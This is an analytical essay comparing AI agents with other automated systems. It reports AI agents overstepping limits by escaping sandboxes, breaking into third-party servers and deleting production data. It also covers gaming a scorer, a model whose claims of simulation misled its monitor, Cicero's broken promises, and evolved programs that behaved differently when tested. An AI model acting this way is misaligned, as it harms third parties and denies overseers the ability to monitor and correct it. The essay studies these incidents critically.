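Anthropic's September tests are the best available comparison of models under similar conditions. In a simulated hacking exercise, a model could get the flag only by going outside the permitted area. Anthropic counted the runs in which a model did something severely harmful, such as deceiving a person or breaking into a third party's system. In separate simulated coding and data tasks, it counted attempts to escape the sandbox.

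| Model | Severely harmful action in the hacking exercise | Attempt to leave the sandbox |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

When only the model changed, the rate of severe harm ranged from 12 to 82 percent. The loop cannot explain that range, since all eight models ran in a loop. With 150 runs, small differences such as the one between Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 could easily be chance.

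The two columns also rank the models differently, so no single number for "recklessness" would predict both results. Mythos 5.1 never tried to leave the sandbox, but did something severely harmful in a third of the hacking runs. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the model most likely to leave its sandbox, although Sonnet 4.6 has a higher rate in Anthropic's chart.

Rates in daily use are probably much lower, because an automated tester adapted each scenario to draw out bad behaviour and an honest agent could not finish the tasks. In every harmful run, the model also reasoned that at least part of the situation was fake, correctly, since the whole test was a simulation. The figures would be less worrying if models behaved badly only when they correctly identified a simulation, but Mythos 5 also concluded that its situation was fake when it was on the real internet.

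The figures in Anthropic's system cards are more encouraging. *Reckless Agentic Behavior* gives failure rates on a test of destructive actions on live systems: 25.0 percent for Claude Opus 4.5, 8.2 percent for Opus 4.6 and 0.8 percent for Mythos Preview. It also reports a test that restarted Claude Code sessions partway through, in which Opus 4.6 acted destructively 40 to 48 percent of the time and Mythos Preview 18 to 25 percent. The first test suggests a tenfold improvement from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, but the second suggests only about a twofold one.

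Progress on one test does not always carry over to another. The card for Opus 4.8 reports a substantial reduction in reckless and destructive actions from Opus 4.7, but in the later hacking exercise Opus 4.8 did severe harm nearly twice as often as Opus 4.7. Anthropic acknowledges that its pre-release checks gave no warning of how Mythos 5 would behave.

The set-up around the model can matter even more. After the July attack, OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises computer systems while working on ExploitGym. The rate fell by more than 99% when OpenAI replaced the bare research set-up with the harness and standing instructions from its products. Because OpenAI changed the harness and the instructions together, the test can't show which did more. OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary, and it has an interest in showing that its products are safe. Still, even a much smaller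 drop would be hard to reconcile with blaming the loop itself, because the product harness is also an agent loop.

### Whether basic engineering would have been enough

Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former OpenAI safety engineer, holds the operator responsible. In an interview that the institute quotes, Khlaaf argues that "very basic engineering practices" could have "perfectly prevented" the attack on Hugging Face. Khlaaf adds that talk of models with autonomy or intent is convenient for OpenAI, because it excuses the company and makes its products seem extremely powerful. The security expert Marcus Hutchins told Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* that OpenAI's first announcement was "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second".

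OpenAI's own timeline supports Khlaaf on prevention. In late May, one of its teams noticed an agent using a message board and getting onto the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about the security tests. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* highlights that the staff on call then advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 5 July, OpenAI found that agents had taken control of an internal server. It took the server offline, fixed the weaknesses it knew about and resumed the tests two days later. The new episode began the day after the tests resumed.

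Stopping the tests until somebody had understood the earlier incidents would have prevented this attack, even though nobody at OpenAI knew about the faults that let the agents get past barriers. OpenAI calculates that its present monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate makes the monitoring look somewhat better than it is, because OpenAI improved its detection of this behaviour after studying the attack.

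The reply to Khlaaf is that knowing what would have prevented the incidents doesn't explain them. Anthropic agrees that sealed test environments would have prevented its July incidents, but notes that containment doesn't address why the models acted as they did. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators at OpenAI, called the agents' conduct "a major warning shot" in a personal essay for Planned Obsolescence. Sealed environments would have contained the agents without changing their tendency to attack a third party when a task proves impossible.

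Khlaaf's objection to "intent" does not count against this reply, because a disposition in a model is only a tendency to produce certain output in certain conditions. Researchers can measure that tendency by running the model many times. The difference between 12 and 82 percent is real whether or not anything in either model counts as intention.

A simple calculation shows why both sides can be right. Suppose an operator launches 20,000 runs, the model attempts a break-in in one run out of 100, one attempt in ten gets past the barriers, and monitoring stops half of those in time. The number of successful break-ins is then

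20,000 × 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 10.

Halving any of these numbers halves the result, and reducing any of them to zero prevents every break-in, so the blame can't be meaningfully divided into percentages for the model and the operator. It is more useful to ask which number somebody could most easily have reduced. In July, that was almost certainly the number for one of OpenAI's barriers or monitors.

In practice, one failure can also make others more likely. At OpenAI, an agent that got past a barrier could share its method with hundreds of others. At Anthropic, a model's reasoning could mislead the monitoring. One of the company's monitors, tested afterwards on the Mythos 5 incident, flagged only about 1 percent of the model's actions because the model's repeated statements that everything was simulated persuaded the monitor too. With those statements removed, it flagged about 50 percent.

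Auto mode's check varied just as much from model to model. Anthropic found that it would have blocked 66 percent of Mythos 5's actions and 55 percent of Opus 4.7's, but only 7 percent of the internal research model's, perhaps because that model's run resembled an ordinary exercise. Engineers who test a safeguard on one model cannot assume it will work as well on another.

Blaming the research model does not excuse OpenAI, which trained it, chose its tasks, built its test environment and decided what to monitor. If faulty training exercises gave the model a tendency to cheat, those exercises were also OpenAI's. At PocketOS, by contrast, different companies supplied the model, the harness and the database, so each could blame the others.

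Khlaaf's remedy also works better for a laboratory than for most users. A security test can run on sealed computers because it doesn't need to change anything outside them. An agent that manages a company's bookings has to reach the bookings, and one that answers email has to read messages from strangers. The operator can narrow that access, keep backups and hold risky actions for approval, but cannot remove the access without making the agent useless. The remaining risk depends heavily on whether the model does harm in one run out of eight or in four out of five.

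## Whether other AI and ordinary automation fail in the same way

Cal Newport's fourth premise is that powerful AI outside agent loops raises no comparable worry. He supports it with the examples of AlphaFold, Tesla's driving software and Cicero. Each tests the premise differently, because AlphaFold cannot act on anything, Tesla's software acts on public roads, and Cicero acts only within a board game.

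### AlphaFold

AlphaFold returns the predicted positions of a protein's atoms and stops. Newport points out that nobody worries it will start studying other kinds of biological structure. It has no way to do so, because it makes no tool calls and nothing prompts it for a next step.

A chemist who trusts a wrong AlphaFold prediction might spend months on a drug that does not fit its target. But the chemist has to act on the prediction for it to do harm, so it is fairer to compare AlphaFold with an LLM without a harness, which cannot delete anything either.

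A laboratory could build a harness around AlphaFold in which machines automatically made whichever proteins looked promising, without anyone checking. This system might waste expensive materials or make something hazardous, but it could not break into another company's servers, because AlphaFold outputs the positions of atoms, which are not commands to a computer. An LLM can output valid commands for almost any computer system, so a harness gives it much more reach.

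### Tesla's driving software

Newport writes that "no Tesla has ever decided to start ignoring traffic laws" to pursue goals of its own. Teslas do break traffic laws while driving themselves, so the claim can hold only for violations committed in pursuit of such goals.

In October 2025 the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation into about 2.9 million cars with Full Self-Driving, Tesla's most advanced driver-assistance system. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) counts 58 reported incidents, including 14 crashes, with 23 injuries and no deaths. Most reports describe cars running red lights or moving into oncoming lanes. In six, the car entered an intersection on a red light and then crashed. In at least some of the red-light cases, the car had first stopped completely. Several incidents happened at the same intersection in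 Joppa, Maryland, which suggested a repeatable fault, and Tesla has since made changes to address it.

All Global News' *Tesla FSD Red Light & Lane Crossing Complaints Surge* reported that a later letter from NHTSA to Tesla raised the count to 80 or more. CBT News' *NHTSA escalates Tesla FSD investigation after additional crashes* listed the red-light investigation as still active when NHTSA moved a separate investigation, into how FSD copes with poor visibility, to a more advanced stage. NHTSA links the visibility investigation to nine crashes, one of them fatal.

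Two newer cases are less settled. *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man* (Lambert, 2026) reported in September that a Model 3 had killed an 82-year-old man in New Jersey. Tesla's data showed that driver assistance was on, but not whether it was FSD or the simpler Autopilot. In October, NHTSA began reviewing a petition alleging that Tesla's Robotaxis speed in school zones. Its *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) lists four reports, three from social media, and no crashes among about 1,000 vehicles.

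These counts are enough to show that a powerful system can give cause for concern even outside an agent loop. An open investigation does not establish that the software is defective, and determining whether FSD breaks the law more often than people do would require the distance driven and a comparable count for human drivers.

Newport's qualification about goals holds, but it does not set a Tesla apart from AI agents. Nothing in the regulator's account suggests that a car had any goal beyond finishing the trip. Some drivers complained that FSD misread the traffic signal. If so, running it would be closest to a scope mistake. The agents that deleted Baude's lecture notes and the 48,000 project files showed no sign of private goals either, and Newport himself denies that agents have hidden agendas.

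A clearer difference is that FSD can take fewer kinds of action than an AI agent. It can steer, accelerate and brake, which is enough to kill somebody, but if a locked gate blocks the car, FSD will not search the owner's files for the code.

Drivers supervise Tesla's FSD much as experienced users supervise coding agents, without approving each action. Tesla requires the driver to watch constantly and intervene when necessary, and the driver remains legally responsible. NHTSA is examining whether FSD always leaves enough time to intervene, because some reports describe a sudden move into an oncoming lane. At 40 miles per hour, a driver who needs 1.5 seconds to react travels about 27 metres in that time, and a coding agent's delete command can leave its user even less time to react.

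### Cicero's moves and messages

In Diplomacy, seven players compete for territory on a map of Europe. They negotiate in private, make promises that the rules do not enforce, and then all submit their moves at the same time. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, describe how Meta's system handles this:

1. A planning program predicts what every player will do, using the board and the conversations so far.
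2. The planner chooses Cicero's own moves, along with moves that it would like the other player in the conversation to make.
3. A language model writes a message that fits those moves.
4. Filters remove messages that are nonsensical, contradict the plan or would weaken Cicero's position.

The planner repeats its calculation whenever Cicero sends or receives a message. When the turn ends, Cicero plays the latest plan, which is the set of moves a with the highest value of

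u(a) + λ log τ(a).

Here u(a) is the expected value of the moves given the predictions, and τ(a) is the probability that a human player would make them after the same conversation. The second term raises the score of moves that fit the players' conversation, but Meta set λ at only 0.003. A move that people would make a hundred times less often than another still scores higher if its expected value is greater by more than 0.003 × ln 100, or about 0.014.

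Cicero can therefore break a promise without any part of the system planning a lie, because the promise can match its plan when sent and another player's message can change that plan a few minutes later.

Meta entered Cicero in 40 online games without telling the other players that it was a machine. It averaged more than twice their score. Bakhtin and colleagues wrote that their design had made Cicero "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". According to the essay *We need to talk about Cicero*, team member Mike Lewis implied in a tweet that Cicero could not deliberately deceive.

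In *AI Deception* (2023), Park, Goldstein and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion from records of Cicero's games. They called it "an expert liar" and accused it of "premeditated deception", including planning a fake alliance to trick a player. They define deception as systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of something other than the truth. Lewis's word "deliberately" implies a stricter standard, so the dispute is partly about definitions.

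Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, tried to measure deception in 24 new games between Cicero and people. The people marked 14.4 percent of the messages they received from Cicero as lies, compared with 7.1 percent of those from other people. But a program that compared promises with moves flagged broken commitments in 0.76 percent of Cicero's messages to people, compared with 1.5 percent of people's messages to one another.

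The players knew that a machine was taking part, which may have made them suspicious, and they were poor judges of lying anyway. Only about half of the broken commitments the program flagged were real, and it could not detect a false promise of alliance that mentioned no particular move. That is the kind of deception Park and colleagues alleged, so the 0.76 percent figure does not rule it out.

Cicero's design gives reasons to doubt both sides. Lewis's claim is too strong because one filter estimated how each possible message would change the other players' moves and removed messages that would hurt Cicero's plan. The filter was meant to stop Cicero from revealing its attacks in advance, but choosing messages by their effect on other people can also favour misleading ones.

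Some of Cicero's false messages were probably just language model errors. In tests without filtering, experts judged about 7 percent of the model's messages inconsistent with Cicero's plan. In another test, a filter caught 65 percent of such messages while removing 24 percent of all messages. If both results carried over to real games, about 3 percent of the messages Cicero sent would still have contradicted its plan. Jonathan May, who worked on the 24-game study, says in USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024) that Cicero's messages are "not reflective of what it's actually doing".

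An expert liar should also gain from lying. Wongkamjan and colleagues had copies of Cicero play one another with different kinds of messages, and the best kind added only about 0.2 supply centres, the territories that count towards victory. Playing as France instead of Russia added 2.8. Copies of Cicero may be harder to mislead than people, but the result suggests that Cicero won mainly through its moves. On this evidence, Cicero broke promises, though probably less often than people did, and calling it an "expert liar" is an exaggeration.

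Newport observes that Cicero never tried to talk an opponent into giving it access to the internet. Its planner could not have chosen that goal, because it can choose only moves in Diplomacy. The design also limits the effect of an opponent's message. A message changes the planner's predictions, but the planner rejects a proposal that would leave Cicero exposed. An ordinary harness, by contrast, puts a stranger's text into the same prompt as the user's instructions. These limits on Cicero support Newport's view that a language model is safer when something else chooses the actions.

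### Winning the score without doing the job

Agents at OpenAI spent days trying to fool a scorer that they believed would check their work. Much simpler systems without a language model have also found ways to score well without doing what their developers wanted.

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a reinforcement learning agent trained to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The researchers wanted it to finish the race, but they rewarded it with the game's points, which are awarded for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, yet it scored 20 percent more than human players on average.

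Programs produced by digital evolution have done the same. In digital evolution, a computer makes many slightly altered copies of a program, scores them, and makes the next generation from the highest-scoring ones. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 anecdotes from researchers in the field. Several concern GenProg, which uses evolution to repair faulty software and scores each candidate by the tests it passes.

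In one experiment, the tests compared each program's output with correct answers stored in text files. After several generations, many programs had perfect scores although they were still broken. One program had deleted the answer files, so every program passed because there was nothing left to compare its output with. In another experiment, GenProg had to repair a program that sorted numbers. It made the program always return an empty list, which passed the test because an empty list has nothing out of order.

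Some of the evolved programs behaved differently when tested. The researcher Charles Ofria wanted to keep a population of self-copying programs from evolving to copy faster, so he tested each new mutant separately and removed any that copied faster than its parent. The programs evolved to stop copying when they received the test inputs, so the faster ones survived. When Ofria made the test inputs resemble normal conditions, programs evolved that copied faster only some of the time, and some of them still passed the test.

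These programs did not understand the test. Random changes produced many variants, and the search kept those that scored well. Newport's explanation, that an LLM produces plausible text without respecting norms, does not apply to this process, which produces no text and imitates nobody. A search for high scores is enough to cause this failure when the score differs from what people want.

These cases don't show how common the problem is, because Lehman and colleagues chose the best stories from 90 submissions. The researchers report, though, that a mismatch between the score and what the experimenters intended is probably the most common way digital evolution surprises people. The experiments also had much lower stakes. The boat circled in a game, and the missing answer files spoiled one experiment. Researchers looked at the results before using them and could change the scoring and start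 again.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Software that does not learn can also cause a disaster when it runs fast and unsupervised. On 1 August 2012, the American stockbroker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because of a fault in the program that sent its orders to stock exchanges. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the fault back nine years. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

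The program divided each customer's order into smaller ones and sent those to the exchanges. It contained an old function called Power Peg, which in outline worked like this:

```
for each customer order:
    repeat until the count of traded shares reaches the order:
        send a smaller order to an exchange
```

Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program, which left Power Peg with no way to stop. Knight did not test Power Peg again after the change.

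In July 2012 Knight prepared for a new trading scheme at the New York Stock Exchange. Its programmers reused a setting that had once switched on an old function called Power Peg, which they intended to replace with new code. A technician copied the new code to seven of the eight servers and missed the last. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to do so.

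On 1 August, before the market opened, Knight received 212 customer orders that had that setting and went to the eighth server. In response, the server sent millions of orders, which led to 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want, and had sold another $3.15 billion of shares short, which it would have to buy back later.

From about 8:01 that morning, before the market opened at 9:30, one of Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". The emails were a warning, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff generally did not read them.

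Knight's staff made the problem worse when they first tried to fix it. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, so those servers began running Power Peg too. Coding agents have also caused further damage while trying to undo a mistake, but this isn't peculiar to LLMs, since the people at Knight did the same.

Many of the safeguards Knight lacked resemble those missing at PocketOS. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it did not stop any trades. Knight's main monitoring tool depended on people watching a screen and sent no automatic alerts. The firm also did not compare the orders leaving the program with those coming in, which would have revealed that 212 orders had become millions. The SEC warned that speed can turn "an otherwise manageable error into an extreme event". Knight paid $12 million to settle the charges,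 according to NYU Law.

Knight had already lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly kept using test data from a weekend exercise after the market opened on Monday. This resembles a scope mistake by an agent. Knight fixed the system involved but did not ask whether its other systems needed better limits.

### What changes between the examples

These cases differ in at least four ways that affect what can go wrong.

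| System | What chooses the actions | How open-ended the choice is | What it can change | Whether anyone checks first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold | Nothing; it only returns a prediction | It can return only a structure | Nothing by itself | A scientist decides how to use the result |
| Tesla's FSD | Neural networks | Steering, accelerating and braking | Where a car goes on public roads | No; the driver has to intervene |
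| Cicero | A planning program | Moves in one game, plus messages | The game and what its opponents believe | Filters check messages; nobody checks moves |
| Boat-racing agent | A policy trained on points | Controls for one boat | The game | No |
| GenProg's candidates | Random changes, selected by test score | Wide, since the changes alter working code | Files on the test computer | Not before a candidate runs |
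| Knight's order program | Fixed rules | Orders to buy or sell shares | The firm's money and share prices | Not for these orders |
| Unsupervised coding agent | An LLM | Any command it can write | Whatever its account can reach | No, or only an automated check |

AlphaFold differs from the coding agent in every column. Tesla's software and Cicero both act without a person approving each action, but neither has an LLM choosing what to do, and both have far fewer possible actions. Newport attributes their better behaviour to how they plan. It could equally come from having fewer actions to choose from and being able to affect less, since they differ from the coding agent in all three ways at once.

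To separate the explanations, we need cases where only some of them apply. OpenAI's service with a fixed set of outcomes uses an LLM but doesn't give it an open-ended choice. Agents that write proofs can write almost anything, but a program checks each proof before anyone relies on it. GenProg's candidate programs involve no LLM, but they have a wide choice of actions and access to files. One of them deleted the files it was supposed to match.

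That is only one anecdote from an experiment, but it suggests that removing the LLM would not make an unrestricted loop safe. The choice of model still matters, as Anthropic's comparison of eight models showed. A model's tendencies can do more damage when it has a wide range of possible actions, and narrowing that range can make even a reckless model fairly harmless.

### What an LLM adds to old risks

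Speed, missing limits and confusion between test and live systems were all dangerous before LLMs. An LLM makes them harder to control because engineers can no longer list in advance what the system will try. Knight's program could lose money only by sending orders, so a cap on orders would have contained the losses. At PocketOS, an engineer thinking only about the agent's routine task on a test system would have had little reason to limit a key stored in an unrelated file.

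Gaming a score also becomes possible where nobody has trained the system. The boat agent learned to circle by playing one game repeatedly, and the trick would have been useless elsewhere. OpenAI's agents could devise a new shortcut during a single run on live systems, without researchers first watching thousands of harmless attempts.

AI agents can also fail by following planted instructions. Knight's program read orders in a fixed format, so a sentence such as "ignore your limits" could not have affected it. A coding agent may act on that sentence if it appears on a web page. Cicero's planner shows that developers can let a system read rivals' messages without treating them as commands, but this is much easier when a rulebook defines every permitted move.

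An LLM can sometimes respond to a warning when software with fixed rules would not. A written notice forbidding access made Claude Opus 4.7 much less likely to keep engaging with a real company. Knight's program kept trading after another part of the system had recorded that the customers' orders were complete, because nobody had written code to pass that information to it.

But a fault in an LLM is much harder to locate and remove. The SEC traced Knight's loss to a counter moved in 2005 and a server missed in July 2012, and copying the right code to that server would have prevented it. An LLM's tendency to overreach can't be traced to specific errors like these. Developers can retrain the model and test it again, but this only changes the failure rate, which may fall on one test and rise on another.

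## What news reports blame

Part of Cal Newport's complaint is that people talk about "AI" going rogue when they mean one specific kind of system. If news reports are responsible for that confusion, we would expect their headlines to blame AI in general and leave out the agent, the access somebody gave it and the lack of supervision.

### Twenty headlines on four incidents

The table sorts twenty headlines by what they blame. They cover the break-in at Hugging Face, the deletion of PocketOS's database, an outage at Amazon's cloud division in December 2025, and the loss of a Swedish reality series in October 2026. The headlines illustrate how journalists word such stories. They are not a random sample, and seven come from a single list, the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1604*, so the proportions are weak evidence about the press as a whole.

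| What the headline names | Hugging Face | PocketOS | Amazon outage | Swedish series | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| An AI agent | 4 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 9 |
| Only "AI" | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| AI models or AI tools | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Something other than AI | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

News reports most often blame an "agent". On the Hugging Face break-in, the Guardian wrote "AI agent went rogue and hacked startup by itself", and Reuters, Wired and the New York Times all wrote of OpenAI's "rogue" agent or agents. On PocketOS, Tom's Hardware and *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026) both named an agent. Three headlines about the Swedish series also named an agent: *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* (Örn, 2026), *Did an AI agent delete an entire season* (Euronews, 2026) and *Rogue AI agent reportedly deletes full season of Swedish TV show* (TechRadar).

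Five headlines refer only to "AI". Three of them are about the Swedish series. In *Medie*, for the Danish newspaper B.T., Elmelund (2026) reported that a new season was "deleted by AI". The other two are Utley's (2026) *An Entire Season Of The Challenge Reportedly Got Deleted By AI* and Prada's (2026) *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show’s Entire Season*. The remaining headlines are Gizmodo's *Amazon Reportedly Pins the Blame for AI-Caused Outage on Humans* and the Atlantic's *A Startling Glimpse at AI’s Ruthless Efficiency*.

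Most of these five headlines describe single events and do not blame AI in general. "Deleted by AI" describes one event, just as "House destroyed by fire" would. Only two of the twenty headlines generalize about AI. The Atlantic's presents ruthless efficiency as a trait of AI itself, and the Washington Post's, "AI models are breaking out of their cages," refers to AI models without naming a company.

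Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* and TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* both blamed AI tools for the Amazon outage. Three of the twenty headlines directed blame away from AI. A second New York Times headline began "OpenAI Ignored Employees", CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms* presented Amazon's account as fact, and Ålandstidningen's *Tekniskt haveri* (2026) blamed a "technical breakdown".

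Journalists often switch terms within one article. Örn's headline has "AI agent", but the first sentence has "AI". Prada does the reverse. The New York Times headline blames OpenAI, and the article starts with "OpenAI's artificial intelligence" going rogue. The switching seems to come more from habit and lack of space than from a belief that all AI is at fault.

Newport's complaint is more accurate about what the headlines omit. None of the twenty mentions the access someone had given the agent, and none uses the word "unsupervised". The Guardian's "by itself" comes closest, but it makes the lack of supervision sound like an achievement.

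The articles themselves often include the missing information about what people did or failed to do. Örn's second paragraph reports that the production company let the agent into its server, and CRN's first sentence mentions engineers who allowed Amazon's agent to make changes. The Washington Post starts by reporting that OpenAI's staff failed to notice for weeks. But Mallett's report on PocketOS never mentions the key that let the agent delete the database.

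A headline can also name the wrong product. In March 2026 the Guardian reported a rise in the number of AI chatbots ignoring human instructions. In the podcast episode *AI Reality Check*, Newport attributed the rise to home-made agents that people ran without safeguards, and to viral posts about them. If Newport is right, the word "chatbots" would worry many people who have never used an agent, while people running agents might not realise the warning applies to them. Mallett's summary wrongly describes Cursor as "operated by Anthropic", which only supplies the model.

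No headline calls a failure inevitable. OpenAI came closer in its first announcement about the Hugging Face break-in, which said it expected such incidents to become "more commonplace". The Associated Press, in coverage Newport quoted in July, called the break-in a "told-you-so moment" for researchers who had long warned about the technology. That treats the break-in as evidence about AI in general, but The Hill, which Newport also quotes, wrote that "some of its AI agents went rogue".

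### The lost season of *The Challenge*

On 14 October 2026, the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet reported that an AI agent had deleted the finished second season of *The Challenge Sverige*, about five weeks before its premiere. Anonymous sources told the newspaper that the production company, Mastiff, had given the agent access to the server that held the edited programmes. The broadcaster, TV4, confirmed a "technical breakdown" but told Aftonbladet that it knew nothing about any AI.

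Örn's summary for the Swedish news site Omni appeared that morning with the sources' allegation in the headline. Eight minutes later, Ålandstidningen, a Swedish-language newspaper in Finland, published a news agency's report on the same story with a headline that gave only what TV4 had confirmed. Both outlets had the same facts, so the difference was an editorial choice about whether to print an anonymous allegation as the cause.

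By the next day TV4 was blaming human error and a failed backup. In Prada's article for Vice, the headline asks whether AI deleted the season, the summary beneath it gives TV4's explanation, and the text then states as fact that "an AI agent deleted an entire upcoming season". Prada introduces the story as a repeat of PocketOS ("it happened again"), which may be why the claim about AI seemed believable. A day after that, Utley's headline still described the season as "reportedly" deleted by AI.

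*No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) reported on 19 October that TV4 had investigated and found that a person had deleted the programmes, with no AI involved. The raw footage survived, so the editors could cut the season again, but the premiere moved to 2027. C21Media's *TV4 blames human error rather than rogue AI for Challenge Sweden delay* also reported TV4's denial that AI was responsible.

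TV4's account is better supported. It comes from an inquiry, and TV4's programme director, Mia Lindqvist, put her name to it. The sources for the other version are anonymous and may have been repeating a rumour. The headlines that mention AI add no further evidence, because they all go back to Aftonbladet. But TV4 was explaining an embarrassing loss, and outsiders cannot check its findings without the server's records.

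A working backup would have saved several weeks of editing whether a person or an agent deleted the files. "AI deletes TV show" is a more entertaining story than "backup fails", but a production company trying to avoid the same loss would learn more from the story about the backup.

In the original allegation, Aftonbladet's sources said that somebody let an agent into a server and it deleted a project. They did not describe the agent disobeying anyone, yet TechRadar's page title includes "Rogue AI agent", and both reports of TV4's denial use "rogue" for the claim that TV4 rejected. Three months after the Hugging Face break-in, news reports had extended the word from agents that broke explicit rules to what would at most have been an accident.

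The mistake could also enter official statistics. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that automatically collects and classifies AI incidents from news reports. If such a system relied on the first day's coverage of *The Challenge*, it could count an incident that involved no AI.

### "User error, not AI"

Amazon's answer about its own agent, Kiro, looks like the same one TV4 gave. In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that Kiro had caused a 13-hour interruption at Amazon Web Services, the company's cloud division. According to GeekWire, four people familiar with the matter said engineers had let Kiro make changes, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". The interruption affected a tool customers use to track their spending in one region of mainland China.

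Amazon responded with a public correction that blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". Unlike TV4, Amazon did not deny that AI took part. It told reporters that Kiro's involvement was a "coincidence", because the same problem could have arisen with any developer tool or with a person typing commands.

Gizmodo reports that Kiro's changes normally needed approval from two people. In this case, Kiro was working with an engineer who had unusually broad permissions, and Amazon's systems gave Kiro the same ones, so it could make the change without anyone else's approval. CRN adds that, according to Amazon, Kiro asks for authorisation by default and users decide which actions it may take.

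The outage required both permission to delete the environment and a decision to delete it. Amazon's correction is about the permission, while the Financial Times's story was mainly about the decision. Amazon is right that stricter permissions would have prevented the outage, and it has since required a second person to review access to live systems. But to show that Kiro's part was a coincidence, Amazon would need evidence that an engineer with the same problem and permissions would have been about as likely to delete everything and start again. Gizmodo concedes that a person could have made the same error, but notes that no person did.

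A senior AWS employee quoted by The Decoder gave a better summary: "The engineers let the AI agent resolve an issue without intervention." The quote includes both the agent and the lack of supervision. The employee also called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable", criticizing the people who allowed them.

Amazon also disputed the number of outages. The Financial Times had reported two incidents at AWS, and Amazon called the claim about the second "entirely false". A spokesperson later told GeekWire that the second incident had happened, but in a part of Amazon outside AWS.

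*2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)* (Quinn, 2026) reports that Amazon published another correction on 11 March, after the Financial Times linked several outages on Amazon's shopping site to code written by AI. Amazon replied that none of the outages involved such code and only one involved an AI tool. In that case, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that the tool had taken from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon called the cause "unrelated to AI".

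That goes too far, because the bad advice was one of the causes. But an engineer received the advice and acted on it, so this was not an unsupervised run. Counting it as another failure by an agent is the mistake Newport complains about.

Amazon has a commercial reason to insist that the cause was "not AI", because it sells agents to AWS customers, as GeekWire notes. Its reply resembles Newport's argument, since both blame how people set up the system rather than AI. But Newport uses the argument to hold companies responsible, while Amazon attributes the error to a user, even though the user was an Amazon engineer and the access controls were Amazon's own.

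### Why an agent's confession proves little

When PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, asked the agent why it had deleted the database, it produced what Crane called a written confession. In Mallett's headline the agent "apologized", but in the passage Mallett quotes it admits fault without apologising. The Russian and Ukrainian reports on the 48,000 deleted files both put the agent's admission, "I broke something", in their headlines. A confession gives journalists a culprit and a good quotation, and they can report it without explaining API tokens or Windows junctions.

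The model's confession is poor evidence of what caused the deletion because the model generates it afterwards, in reply to the user. If the user asks "Why did you ignore my rules?", the prompt already contains an accusation. A different model given the record of the run as its own would probably write an equally fluent confession, even though it had deleted nothing.

Some parts of a confession can still be useful because people can check them. The PocketOS agent wrote "you never asked me to delete anything", which Crane could compare with his instructions. It also wrote that it deleted the volume to "fix" the login problem. The record can make that explanation plausible but can't confirm it. A better test would be to resample the run, as Anthropic did with its own incidents, once with the login problem and once without it.

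Reasoning that a model writes before it acts is somewhat better evidence, because it can influence the command that follows, but Newport warns against trusting even this. He cites studies in which models gave plausible reasoning that had little to do with how they reached their answers. He also cites research suggesting that telling an LLM in its prompt that it is an AI system makes it more likely to produce stories about AI running amok, because its training data contains many of them. He says that presenting selected passages as proof of malicious intent "borders on research malpractice".

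A reader of Newport's essay made the good point that describing agents as having beliefs and goals can produce testable predictions. For example, OpenAI's agents wrote that a scorer would check how they had found their answers. Researchers could treat this written reasoning as a hypothesis about why the agents attacked, and test it by running agents with a prompt saying that nobody would check. If that belief drove the attack, these agents should attack much less often.

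Confessions also draw attention away from the people who set up the system. The entry *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* in the OECD's incident monitor attributes the deletion to the agent's "autonomous decision". It mentions neither the key the agent found nor the hosting company's failure to ask for confirmation. The entry is labelled "AI generated", so a language model wrote this explanation too. Crane, who published the confession, wrote that the story was about an industry that connects agents to live systems before building the safeguards, not "about one bad agent or one bad API".

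### The dispute over "rogue"

David Krueger, who teaches AI at the University of Montreal and campaigns against the race to build superintelligence, used the word "rogue" before the Hugging Face break-in made it common. *Rogue AI is already here* (Krueger, 2026), published in March, described three incidents. An agent published an attack on a software engineer who had rejected its code. Another deleted emails belonging to Summer Yue, a safety director at Meta, while she repeatedly told it to stop. A third, in China, diverted computing power to mine cryptocurrency.

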